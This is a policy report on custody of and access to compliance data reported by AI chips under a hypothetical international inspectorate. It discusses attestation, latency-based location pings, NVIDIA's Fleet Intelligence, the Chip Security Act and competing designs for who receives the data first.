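# Custody of and Access to Compliance Data from AI Chips under an International Inspectorate

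## What do AI chips report, and what is custody of that data?

AI chips are the specialised processors on which companies train and run AI models. A chip can report its identity, its rough location, how heavily it is being used and whether its built-in software is intact. If states agreed to limit AI development and set up an international inspectorate to check compliance, these reports would become compliance data, meaning evidence of who is following the rules. Someone would have to receive the data, store it, hold the cryptographic keys used to show it is authentic and decide who may read it. The question is whether governments, the chip manufacturers or the inspectorate should do this. No such treaty or inspectorate exists yet.

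The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI is a binding treaty, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law rather than how much computing power anyone may use. It had 21 signatories when Albania signed in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The United States and China are still only talking. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported a new dialogue between the two governments on the risks and benefits of advanced AI. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, say that some methods for checking an agreement are more mature than others, and expect that arrangements acceptable to both sides will need more research and testing.

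Most knowledge of chip reporting comes from export control. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries, smugglers get around the restrictions, and American officials want to know where the chips end up. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, now requires specialised cloud companies outside the US to use its reporting service to prove where their chips are, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests that the same methods could later help to monitor international agreements.

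*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), classifies attackers by how much they will spend and how much they mind being caught. It places the harder cases of treaty verification among attackers who have large resources and do not mind being caught, and it calls for provably secure hardware or software in those cases. A method that catches a shell company that fears detection may therefore do little against a government.

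### Four kinds of chip data

The most basic report is the chip's identity, because every other report depends on it. A suitable chip contains a secret number, the device key, which is supposed never to leave the hardware, and a matching public key, which anybody may have. The chip signs a message with the secret key, and the recipient uses the public key to confirm that the signature came from that particular chip. Serial numbers are weaker proof of identity because they can be copied onto a replica, which cannot produce the chip's signature. Avellar and Grunewald recount the 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly smuggled servers to China and staged non-working replicas for the inspectors, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers.

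An inspectorate with a register of device keys, buyers and declared sites could count chips and inquire about any that stop reporting. Mobile networks already do something similar. A phone transmits a unique number when it registers, and the network refuses it service if that number is on a list of stolen handsets. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a chip register to nuclear material accounting. The drawback for the owner is that a complete register is an inventory of a company's or country's computing power, and anyone who sees successive versions can track its growth.

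Location data can show that a chip is outside a forbidden country, or that its position is consistent with the site its owner declared. A sudden change in reply time may also mean that someone has moved the chip, although a new network connection can have the same effect. Supporters present location as the least intrusive kind of data. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers (*Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, 2025) that a location check would reveal nothing about what the customer does with the chip, "not even where exactly the chip is". That is a fair description of a check on one chip, but data from ten thousand chips could reveal more. IAPS points out that regulators with precise enough readings could identify large clusters and roughly estimate the size of the model in training there. A rival government with the same readings could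 make the same estimate, and might also value knowing where the clusters are.

Usage data comes closest to measuring what a limit on AI development would restrict. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips with meters that count clock cycles or another measure of work and then sign the count. An inspector could add up the counts for a training run and compare the total with a legal threshold, such as the reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations set by a 2023 US executive order.

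Completeness matters because no single chip's meter can show a breach. A chip doing 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second would need about 8,000 years to reach the threshold alone, while 100,000 such chips would need 29 days. The obvious way to cheat is therefore to leave chips out of the total. O'Gara and colleagues make this point when they argue that inspectors also need to know which chips an operator has wired together.

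Usage data also reveals the most. Steady peak activity across many chips, with a certain pattern of traffic between them, is a sign of frontier training. Anyone reading the data could therefore learn when a company began training its next large model and roughly how big the model is, which companies treat as trade secrets.

AI chips today provide telemetry, which consists of regular automatic readings of power draw, temperature, utilisation, memory traffic and errors. NVIDIA collects these readings through a small program on the host computer, the owner's machine that the chips are plugged into. By the company's account, the chip signs its integrity check, but no comparable signature covers the telemetry. A utilisation figure is therefore probably only as reliable as the host computer that relays it, which belongs to the party under inspection. Signed counts of operations are still a proposal,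 and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* ranks them as the most technically ambitious form of monitoring.

The remaining kind of data concerns firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip. An integrity report shows whether the chip is running an approved version. This has little direct bearing on any treaty limit, but altered firmware could falsify the other reports, so an inspector would want the integrity report before believing them. The report reveals little about the owner's business, but it does reveal which version each chip runs, which would help an attacker who knows the flaws in an old version.

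### One attestation, step by step

Attestation is the procedure by which a chip makes a signed statement about its identity and firmware to someone at a distance. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a 2023 document of the body that publishes the internet's technical standards, give the parties names. The chip is the attester. A verifier examines its evidence, and a relying party acts on the verifier's conclusion. One exchange runs like this:

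1. **Challenge.** The verifier sends the chip a random number that it has never used before. The chip must include this number in its answer, so the owner cannot record a good answer on Monday and play it back on Friday.
2. **Measurement.** A protected part of the chip computes a short fingerprint of the firmware and settings. In many devices this happens in layers as the machine starts: permanent code in read-only memory takes the fingerprint of the first program before that program runs, the first program does the same for the next, and so on. A corrupted program gets no chance to describe itself as clean, because the layer below has already measured it.
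3. **Signature.** The chip signs the fingerprints and the random number with its device key.
4. **Check.** The verifier confirms the signature, and confirms through a certificate that the key belongs to a genuine chip. It then compares the fingerprints with reference values, a list of the fingerprints that approved firmware should produce. If they match, the chip passes.

NVIDIA's service follows this process daily or on demand. The company produces the reference values when it builds the firmware, and it also makes the comparison.

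A pass means only that the fingerprints are on the list, so the firmware may still have flaws or hidden functions. Whoever writes the list decides what counts as intact. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness, a quality of a system, from trust, a choice somebody makes about it. An inspectorate that receives only "pass" or "fail" has chosen to trust the verifier. If it also receives the signed evidence and the reference values, it can repeat the comparison itself, but it still depends on the chip and on whoever vouched for the key.

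### One location ping

Attestation does not establish where a chip is. The leading proposal for doing so is to time the chip's replies. A landmark server, which is a trusted machine at a known place, sends the chip an unpredictable challenge and starts a clock. The chip signs and returns the challenge, and the server stops the clock and checks the signature. Most AI chips cannot handle this network traffic alone, so the host computer's processor relays the messages but cannot sign them. An undated technical outline, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests repeating the exchange about twenty times from each landmark and keeping only the fastest reply, since congestion can only slow a message.

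The distance follows from the speed of the signal. The message has to go out and come back, so

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2.

Suppose the owner has declared a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, the landmark is in Singapore, some 300 km away, and the fastest round trip takes 4 milliseconds. Light in a vacuum travels about 300,000 km a second, so it covers about 600 km in half that time, and the chip can be at most that far from the landmark. Light in optical fibre travels at about 200,000 km a second, which reduces the limit to about 400 km. The 600 km limit holds for any connection, but the 400 km limit assumes that the signal went by fibre, and a radio or satellite link could be faster.

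Either figure is enough to rule out mainland China, which is well over 1,000 km from Singapore, but not to confirm that the chip is in Kuala Lumpur. The chip could be anywhere within 400 km of Singapore, an area that includes Singapore itself and a good part of Sumatra. Erich Grunewald, quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, says only that officials "can rule out that the chip is further away".

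The limit shows only how far away the chip could be, because a reply can be delayed for many reasons but cannot arrive sooner than the distance allows. Internet traffic takes detours, and IAPS traces a packet from Moscow to New York that covers 11,050 km, against a direct distance of about 7,500 km. IAPS also gives an average round trip of 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far from Seoul as Shanghai is. A round trip of 356 milliseconds gives a limit of 53,400 km, which is more than the circumference of the Earth and so rules out no location. The owner may also have slowed the reply on purpose, and the landmark cannot tell a deliberate delay from a bad connection.

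IAPS therefore suggests that officials treat a chip's location as unproven if the reply takes longer than a set time. This cut-off must be shorter when the nearest forbidden place is closer to the landmark. To exclude Kaliningrad, in Russia, using a landmark about 100 km away in Gdansk, the cut-off would have to be two-thirds of a millisecond, assuming that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum. Many chips in permitted places would miss this cut-off. Based on its own trials with real network times, IAPS thought that a limit set using the vacuum speed might wrongly fail even nearby chips more than half the time.

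Operators can draw a tighter circle by timing traffic between known landmarks to learn how far a message usually travels in a given time. But this circle relies on typical network speeds rather than a physical limit, so an adversary with a faster connection can defeat it. By renting a private line of unused "dark" fibre, the adversary can make replies arrive faster than ordinary internet traffic and so make a distant chip look near. IAPS estimates that such a line between Kaliningrad and Gdansk would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month, which a state could easily afford.

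Several landmarks locate a chip better than one, because the chip must lie where all their circles overlap. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tested this on a rented cloud machine, using 11 false data-centre locations around the world. The measured times were consistent with the true site and ruled out nine of the false ones, leaving two. One of the 169 landmarks returned a physically impossible time because its operator had registered it in the wrong place. Such a mistake does the same damage as a deliberate lie, which is also possible. IAPS cites work in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks moved a device's apparent position by about 700 km.

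The method has two further limits that matter for a treaty. First, Avellar and Grunewald note that it works only after somebody has installed the chip and connected it to a network, so it cannot locate a chip in a crate or a warehouse. Second, the ping locates the device key, not the chip itself. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that an adversary with physical access might extract the key, and a copy could then answer from Kuala Lumpur while the chip runs elsewhere. They propose recognising each chip by small differences in its hardware instead, and in small-scale tests they re-identified up to 100% of the chips.

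*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a different design that would leave much less data to look after. The chip contacts the landmark, possibly anonymously, and calculates its own position. It then issues a signed statement that it is in an allowed area, without disclosing the measurement. The inspectorate would hold no map of chip locations that could leak. However, it would also have no raw times to re-examine if it doubted the statement, and it would have to trust the chip's hardware far more than the simple ping requires.

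### Five powers in one word

Custody here means holding data with the practical power to keep, withhold, alter or delete it. Access means the right and the practical ability to read it, whoever holds it. Ordinary talk about who should "have" the chip data does not distinguish the two, and it covers at least five separate powers: receiving the data first, holding the keys used to authenticate it, storing it, reading it and deleting it.

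In one morning's record from the example above, the chip registered in Kuala Lumpur responded to the Singapore landmark in 4 milliseconds, its firmware matched the reference values, and it was running at 90% of capacity. Five arrangements could apply to that record.

| Power | Holder in this example | What the holder could do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving first | An independent company that runs the landmark | Drop or delay the record before anyone else has seen it |
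| Holding the keys | The manufacturer, which certified the device key | Vouch for a key that belongs to no real chip |
| Storing | The Malaysian government, which keeps the record encrypted | Lose it, or refuse to hand it over |
| Reading | The inspectorate, which can decrypt it | Copy it, or pass it on |
| Deleting | The government and the inspectorate, by joint decision | Nothing, on paper |

This division of jobs is invented, but published work supports parts of it. For American export controls, CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that a certified third party run the landmark and reporting servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. It also calls for one body to be responsible for knowing where each chip is meant to be, even after several changes of owner. Attestation does not require the jobs to be combined, since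 Birkholz and colleagues allow one organisation to fill several roles and several organisations to share one.

A company that only receives the record cannot change the chip's signed answer without invalidating the signature, but it can misstate the time on its own clock or lose the record. If the same company could also certify keys, it could invent a chip, answer its own challenges and file a perfect record for a chip that does not exist. Suppressing a record is easier than inventing one and requires no keys. Others can detect a suppressed record if they know when it was due. For example, if every chip must answer once a day, anyone with the schedule and the list of chips can spot a missing day, even if they are not allowed to read the entries.

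Deletion is the hardest of the five to assign, because a treaty rule does not ensure that data is actually kept or destroyed. Whoever has the disks can wipe them, whatever the treaty requires. Nobody can later show what was on them unless another party holds a copy or a commitment (a short fingerprint of the record, handed over earlier). Data can just as easily survive when the treaty requires its destruction. A treaty may order everyone to destroy the Kuala Lumpur record after five years, and the government may comply on time, but an inspector who read it in the first week could have written it down.

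## Who receives chip data today?

NVIDIA already collects data on identity, location, usage and firmware from chips that belong to other companies. It built its free reporting service, Fleet Intelligence, to help customers find faulty, overheated or idle chips. The same records are now useful to American export officials because the data can help show whether a chip is still where its buyer said it would be. The service covers only NVIDIA products and has no connection to any treaty, but it is a working example of one company receiving, checking and storing chip data on a large scale.

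### From the customer's server to NVIDIA's cloud

A company must apply to use Fleet Intelligence, and NVIDIA reviews the application before granting access, according to NVIDIA's *Signing Up for Fleet Intelligence*. The customer then installs a small program called the agent on each server that contains graphics processing units (GPUs), the kind of AI chip NVIDIA sells.

The agent sends NVIDIA a description of the machine once, and again whenever something changes. It also sends telemetry at regular intervals. NVIDIA's cloud service compares the new readings with the machine's history, looks for faults and shows the results to the customer on a website.

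For attestation, the agent sends the GPU's signed evidence to a separate service, the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, which returns a pass or a fail to Fleet Intelligence. The customer can see some of the reasons for the result, such as whether the chip's certificate was valid and which measurements did not match. NVIDIA's *Get inventory report*, the technical page that lists everything in the customer's report, does not include the signed evidence, so someone with only the report has to trust NVIDIA's result.

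NVIDIA supports attestation only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Hopper, the older generation that includes the H100, can send telemetry but not attest. According to the release notes in NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence*, the service can also monitor two other generations, Ampere and Ada Lovelace. For all these older chips, NVIDIA gets the serial number from the customer's computer without checking the GPU's own signature. An inspectorate that took over this system would therefore have good evidence of identity for the newest chips but much weaker evidence for the rest.

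NVIDIA publishes the agent's source code, and customers can save a sample of its output to see what it sends. The company says the agent only reads data and cannot change the machine's settings. This is a reasonable answer to a customer who worries about hidden collection, but it does not help an inspector much, because the customer could install an altered copy that sends false readings.

### What the records reveal

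NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* lists dozens of readings and gives a reason for collecting each one. The reasons all concern maintenance, planning or security, but several of the readings would also interest an inspector or a competitor.

| Reading | NVIDIA's reason for collecting it | What else it could show |
|---|---|---|
| GPU serial number | Warranties, returns and inventory | Which chips a company has, and how many |
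| Public IP address | Auditing and tracing outside access | The network the machine uses, and roughly where it is |
| GPU utilisation | Capacity planning | When the chips are busy |
| Activity of the tensor cores, the parts of the chip that do most AI arithmetic | Analysing deep-learning software | How much AI work the chips are doing |
| Traffic on NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs | Finding imbalances in communication between GPUs | Whether the chips are working together on one job |
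| Total energy used | Energy accounting | Whether chips reported as idle were really idle |

The agent does not collect the customer's models or training data. NVIDIA says that it gathers only "machine telemetry and state data". Even so, a reader with these figures could roughly estimate the size of a training run:

operations ≈ number of chips × peak operations per second × share of time active × seconds.

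Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and their tensor cores are active 40% of the time for 29 days. The total is about 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the reporting threshold in the 2023 US executive order. This estimate is probably too high, because the tensor-core reading counts a moment as active if any of the chip's tensor units is working, but it would still be good enough to distinguish a frontier training run from a small one. NVIDIA receives all the data needed to make the estimate.

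The customer's inventory report also gives each machine's city, country, latitude and longitude. *Get inventory report* does not explain where these coordinates come from. The agent collects the machine's public IP address, which is often used to estimate location, but an owner can disguise it by routing traffic through another country. An inspector would need to know the method, because the number of decimal places does not show how accurate the coordinates are. In NVIDIA's sample report, which uses made-up data, the coordinates for a machine in Baltimore have four decimal places, enough to identify a single building, but they point to a spot about 27 km south of the city centre.

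Customers can ask NVIDIA to sign an inventory report with its key. An auditor can then confirm that the report came from NVIDIA and that the customer has not edited it since. But the customer can also limit the report to particular groups of machines or particular dates, so a signed, unaltered report could leave out an entire data centre. The auditor would need to know which filters the customer used, and would also need sales records to find any chips that the customer never enrolled.

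Ordinary software errors can also mislead inspectors. According to the release notes, NVIDIA fixed a bug that gave duplicate serial numbers for its GB200 chips. Duplicates are a nuisance for a maintenance team, but an inspector could take them as evidence of a counterfeit.

### Retention and sharing

Fleet Intelligence keeps data for 365 days unless the customer chooses a different period, according to NVIDIA's *Settings*. Under the default, an investigator who learned in December 2026 of a suspicious transfer in October 2025 would be too late to see the readings from the month of the transfer. A customer who wanted to hide something could also shorten the period in advance.

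Customers can have the service automatically remove machines that have been offline for a set time. The service keeps a list of the removals, and the removed machines still appear in inventory reports. These records would be useful to an inspector, since a chip that has gone offline may have failed or may be on its way to another country.

Other organisations can see the data if the customer invites them. NVIDIA's *Cross-Organizational Data Sharing* says NVIDIA added this feature to help customers get faster technical help from their cloud providers. An administrator at the customer invites an administrator at the other organisation, who can then admit colleagues. The customer gives the group one of two roles. "Cloud Provider" shows slightly more detail about the hardware and lets the group set its own alerts, while "Viewer" is for everyone else. Apart from setting those alerts, outsiders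 cannot change the customer's settings.

The instructions do not mention regulators. A government agency with an account could presumably join as a viewer, but only if the customer invited it. The instructions cover only sharing by the customer, not when NVIDIA itself might give the data to a government, which could have legal powers to demand it.

NVIDIA receives the data first, stores it, can read it and controls the keys that make attestation believable. The customer decides how long to keep the data and whom to invite. If the customer is also the party under inspection, it has a good deal of control over the evidence.

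### From optional tool to condition of sale

When NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, it described the service as "opt-in" and said that customers would install it themselves. *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported on 6 November that Southeast Asian cloud companies now had to register with the service to become official NVIDIA partners.

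On 30 November NVIDIA said it would require Fleet Intelligence for "neocloud" providers (companies whose main business is renting out GPUs) outside the United States. It described the tool as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Department of Commerce that enforces export controls. It also said it would keep checking chips in person at customers' sites.

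NVIDIA says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. One very large training cluster might contain about that many, and NVIDIA says its own cloud business runs hundreds of thousands. The company did not give the total number of its chips in use, so outsiders cannot work out what share the tool covers.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that the announcement gave no starting date and did not say which generations of chip the rule covers or what would happen to a provider that refused. The announcement also left open whether BIS would receive any of the data outside an audit. This last point matters most for custody. If BIS sees records only during audits, the customer knows when officials are looking and roughly what they have seen. If BIS received a regular copy, it would become a second custodian, and the customer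 might have no say in how long BIS kept the data.

The requirement has force because customers want the chips. In November BIS also began requiring licences for exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, a reseller with a base in Malaysia, called the rules "another hurdle" for honest customers and said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). An inspectorate could make the same offer only if a treaty gave it some control over sales.

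The announcement also leaves large gaps. It applies to neoclouds, so it does not cover American cloud companies or foreign companies that use their chips only for their own work. Smugglers will not enrol the chips they have diverted, although a missing chip may be a clue if someone knows it should be reporting.

Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December to answer questions about smuggling and export controls. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether American companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight". Scott also said he would demand that NVIDIA preserve all records related to the inquiry, "no matter how tangential". If Fleet Intelligence holds readings from a customer under investigation,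 such a demand might cover them, even if the customer has asked to have them deleted.

### The Chip Security Act

NVIDIA's requirement is a company policy, and NVIDIA could drop it. The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would legally require some form of chip reporting. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. Congress was still considering it as of 30 November 2026, according to Voltgrid News.

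The bill would apply to the export-control categories for advanced AI chips and the computers built around them. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says each product would need a "chip security mechanism" before export. The mechanism could include regular location checks with a server, software that confirms the chip's identity, or an export certificate. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence that someone had diverted a chip, tampered with it or used it without permission.

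BIS has too few resources to follow chips through long chains of resellers, which is part of the motive for the bill. Transformer reports that BIS has found it almost impossible to crack down on smuggling. The bill would shift much of the daily work to companies. A chip in Kuala Lumpur, for example, would report to a company, which would tell the authorities only if it found credible evidence of a problem.

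Supporters regard this as a protection against surveillance. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, says that companies would hold the location data and government agencies would get no real-time feed. This addresses the fear that officials would constantly monitor every chip. It does less to address the fear that they could obtain the data when they wanted it, because a company that stores location records can receive a legal order to hand them over.

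The arrangement also gives the company a lot of discretion. Suppose the chip in Kuala Lumpur stops responding for a week. The cause could be a power cut, a change of network or smuggling. The company has to decide whether a week's silence is credible evidence, and the chip's owner may be one of its best customers. Until it decides, the authorities may not know that the chip has stopped responding. Shao (2026), in a law journal note, criticises the bill for ambiguous language and a lack of enforcement mechanisms, and argues that it could harm the American chip industry without achieving its security aims. Shao proposes technical and enforcement changes to the bill rather than rejecting the idea altogether.

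Critics also object that any built-in control could weaken the chip's security. They compare the bill to the Clipper Chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s with a built-in way for the government to read messages. The Center for AI Safety replies that the Clipper Chip contained special decryption keys, whereas location verification would not let anyone read encrypted data. That distinction is valid, but any new function may contain mistakes that an attacker could exploit. The risk depends on the design, much of which the bill leaves open.

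The main difficulty with using this model for a treaty is that authorities would receive a report only when something looked wrong. Export officials mainly want leads on missing chips, but treaty parties would also want evidence that the other side's chips were where they should be. The absence of reports would not provide that evidence, because a company might have missed a violation or decided not to report it.

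### China's complaint about the H20

Rival governments may object to tracking functions in American chips. In 2025, China's main cybersecurity regulator summoned NVIDIA for questioning over concerns about such functions in the H20, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*. NVIDIA had designed the H20 for Chinese customers to comply with American export limits.

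In a statement that August, quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025), NVIDIA said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". A kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely, and a backdoor would give someone hidden access to it. NVIDIA argued that hackers could exploit either one. The statement was also a response to some policymakers in Washington who had suggested that exported chips should have kill switches.

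NVIDIA repeated the denial when it announced the software that became Fleet Intelligence, and stressed that customers would install it themselves and could inspect its code. For customers who can refuse the software, this makes it different from a hidden function in the chip, but the difference matters less now that some customers must install it. If the terms of sale require owners to report a chip's location openly, NVIDIA can learn the location without a hidden function.

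A Chinese official could also point to the rest of the November announcement, in which NVIDIA set up a team for "global intelligence" and national security. The team's members have worked in government and will deal with the American intelligence community. This is not evidence that the team will read Fleet Intelligence data, but it makes it harder for NVIDIA to present itself to China as a neutral record-keeper, especially since the same announcement called protecting US national security one of the company's "core priorities".

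The H20 dispute is only limited evidence of how China would respond to a treaty. The regulator was responding to a foreign company's product and to American proposals in which China had no say, and its complaint may have been partly a bargaining move. China might accept similar reporting under an agreement that gave it equivalent data about American chips, but it is unlikely to accept NVIDIA as the sole custodian.

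### CSET's case for a third party

CSET offers an alternative to leaving the system with the chip company. Its September 2026 study, written for American export controls, compared ways of checking a chip's location by their verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. CSET preferred a central system of timed pings, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results, and considered it more robust than video inspections, inspections by mail or inventory software. Fleet Intelligence seems closest to inventory software, although it adds attestation for newer chips.

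The study describes the cost of location verification as "feasible but non-trivial." The companion article, CSET's *Export Controls*, finds pings more cost-effective than physical inspections. Pings also scale better, since a server can ping another thousand chips far more cheaply than an inspector can visit them. The article therefore recommends only a small number of physical inspections.

Accuracy is a bigger problem. Voltgrid News, relying on a Tech Times article about CSET's work, says pings can locate a chip to within about 20 miles (32 km) at best. A circle with that radius covers about 3,200 square kilometres, more than four times the area of Singapore. Such pings could not reliably show whether a chip was in its declared data centre or in another one across town. They also could not show who was using it, and a Chinese company can rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet without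 moving it.

CSET concludes that location verification would help enforcement by producing leads and raising smugglers' costs, but says that its shortcomings have received too little attention. It suggests that companies should first test methods they choose themselves. BIS could then make the best ones compulsory or continue to leave the choice to companies.

CSET leaves open whether BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party should keep track of where each chip is meant to be, but it would put a third party certified by BIS in charge of the servers.

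A chip designer that ran the servers would be collecting evidence against its own customers, and each violation it reported could cost it sales and embarrass it in front of Congress. An independent operator would have less reason to overlook a late reply. It could also serve several chip designers, so officials would not have to combine records from each company's separate system.

For an international inspectorate, however, the certificate would matter as much as the operator's independence from NVIDIA. A company that needed BIS's permission to operate would have a strong incentive to keep BIS satisfied. China's regulator objected to verification functions in American chips, and it would have little reason to prefer a server whose operator needed the American government's approval to stay in business.

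## Should a government, the manufacturer or the inspectorate receive the data first?

An inspectorate would have the best evidence if it received each chip's report at the same time as the government of the country where the chip is, without relying on that government or the manufacturer to pass it on. The published treaty proposals explain how to count and check chips, but mostly leave open who should receive the reports first. The order matters because the first recipient can withhold evidence of a violation while everyone else assumes that the chips comply.

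In all four designs compared here, each chip signs a short message once an hour giving its identity, its firmware version and the amount of work it has done, and the owner's server relays the message. Signed work counts have only been proposed, so the comparison assumes more capable chips than today's. Because the signature exposes any later change, the designs differ mainly in who can delay or suppress a message and who can benefit from reading it.

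| Design | Data path | Who could withhold or delay data | Who could exploit it | What other parties could detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer first | Chip → owner's server → manufacturer → inspectorate | Owner, manufacturer | Manufacturer, and perhaps its home government | Missing reports, if the inspectorate knows which chips should report and when |
| Government first | Chip → owner's server → national authority → inspectorate | Owner, government | Government | Contradictions with inspections or intelligence |
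| Inspectorate first | Chip → owner's server → inspectorate | Owner, government (by blocking the connection), inspectorate | Inspectorate staff, or anyone who breaks into its systems | Very little, unless the inspectorate shares fingerprints of its records |
| Several copies at once | Chip → owner's server → host government, inspectorate and a third holder | Owner, or a government that blocks the connection | Any holder that can read its copy | A missing or altered copy, by comparison with the others |

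### The manufacturer collects and passes on

A treaty could probably start soonest if the manufacturer received the data first and forwarded each report to the inspectorate, because NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence already sends the company data from customers' servers. The manufacturer would also be good at interpreting the reports, since its engineers know how its chips fail and its sales records show which chips should be reporting.

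However, the manufacturer would have the same reason to go easy on good customers as under the Chip Security Act. When a chip suspiciously stopped sending messages, the manufacturer could excuse it or delay reporting it. The inspectorate might notice that messages were missing, but it could not tell whether the chip, the owner or the manufacturer had caused this. The manufacturer could also use the data commercially, since it would know when a customer was running short of chips and, if it rented out chips itself, how busy its competitors were.

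Sending the data to manufacturers first would create a further problem under a treaty between the United States and China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. The paper points out that NVIDIA designs the vast majority of AI chips, but that China is developing its own supply. At first, an American company would therefore hold most of the world's chip data. As Chinese data centres switched to domestic chips, Chinese companies would come to hold the data from those centres, and Beijing would have more influence over these companies than an inspectorate would. In China, the arrangement would then work much like collection by the government.

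### Each government collects and declares

Arms control agreements often begin with states declaring what they have. Scher and colleagues cite the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, whose parties supplied inventories of their largest warships, and the 1991 START I treaty, whose parties exchanged data on the locations of strategic weapons. Owners of AI chips would report to a national authority, which would send the inspectorate a declaration at regular intervals.

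Unlike companies and inspectorates, governments can search sales records, send police to a warehouse and compel chip owners to report. Many companies would also rather give trade secrets to their own government than to a foreign organization, although some might fear their own government more.

The drawback of giving the government the data first is that the party under inspection prepares the evidence. The damage it can do depends on what the treaty requires it to hand over. It can change any number in a declared table of totals, but if the treaty requires the original signed messages, it can leave some out but cannot rewrite the rest. It can also withhold the originals as leverage, as Iran did with recordings from inspectors' cameras at its nuclear sites.

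Other parties would have to check the declaration against what they could find out themselves. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centres as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents (one H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single NVIDIA H100 chip). They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. A government that left a 20,000-chip site out of its declaration would therefore be taking a serious risk, but it might get away with leaving out 500 chips.

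### Chips report directly to the inspectorate

With direct reporting, nobody reads or edits the data on its way to the inspectorate. The owner and the government can still block it, because the owner's server relays it and the government has power over the cables, but they cannot read it if the chip encrypts it for the inspectorate alone.

The advantage of sending the data to the inspectorate first is that it would receive the same data from every country, in the same format, within an hour. Past treaties offer some support for giving this job to an institution. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. In two-party treaties, states inspected each other 95% of the time. Treaties with more parties used an institution's inspectors 47.4% of the time, about ten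 times the rate in two-party treaties. Institutions also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

This is only moderate precedent for an institution in a multilateral AI treaty, because even in treaties with many parties, institutions did the inspecting less than half the time. Andersson Sundén and colleagues see it as strong precedent.

An agreement between only the United States and China would also be of a kind that rarely has an institution. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years, while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. Under an equivalent agreement for AI, each country's chip reports would go directly to its rival.

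If the inspectorate held the only copy of the data, it would be hard to check. Its director could withhold an awkward finding under pressure from a powerful member, and the other members would have no records that could reveal this. A government facing a false accusation would also have no records to disprove it. The inspectorate could reduce both problems by sending every party a daily fingerprint of its records, which would expose later changes without revealing the contents.

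Today's chips are not ready for this design. Scher and colleagues expect that owners could bypass remote monitoring on current hardware, and they think on-chip mechanisms need another two to five years of development to withstand a capable state that fears exposure. Until then, they would rely on continuous monitoring at the site or have owners switch the chips off.

### Several holders receive copies at once

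The chip can sign a message once, and the owner's server can send identical copies to the host government, the inspectorate and a third holder, such as the independent operator that CSET proposes. If each chip sent one message an hour, a cluster of 20,000 chips would produce 480,000 messages a day. If the host government held all of them and the inspectorate held 479,990, comparing the two sets would identify the ten missing messages, and the host could supply them with their signatures intact. Storage would be cheap, because a day's messages would take up about one gigabyte at two kilobytes each.

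Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, apply a similar idea to hardware. They discuss chips with an added security processor that can check or enforce agreed rules. Two rival blocs could each supply a processor, and the device would lock if the two gave different outputs. A country could then trust the device without trusting both processors. Copying records gives weaker protection, because the copies can all match even when the original report is false.

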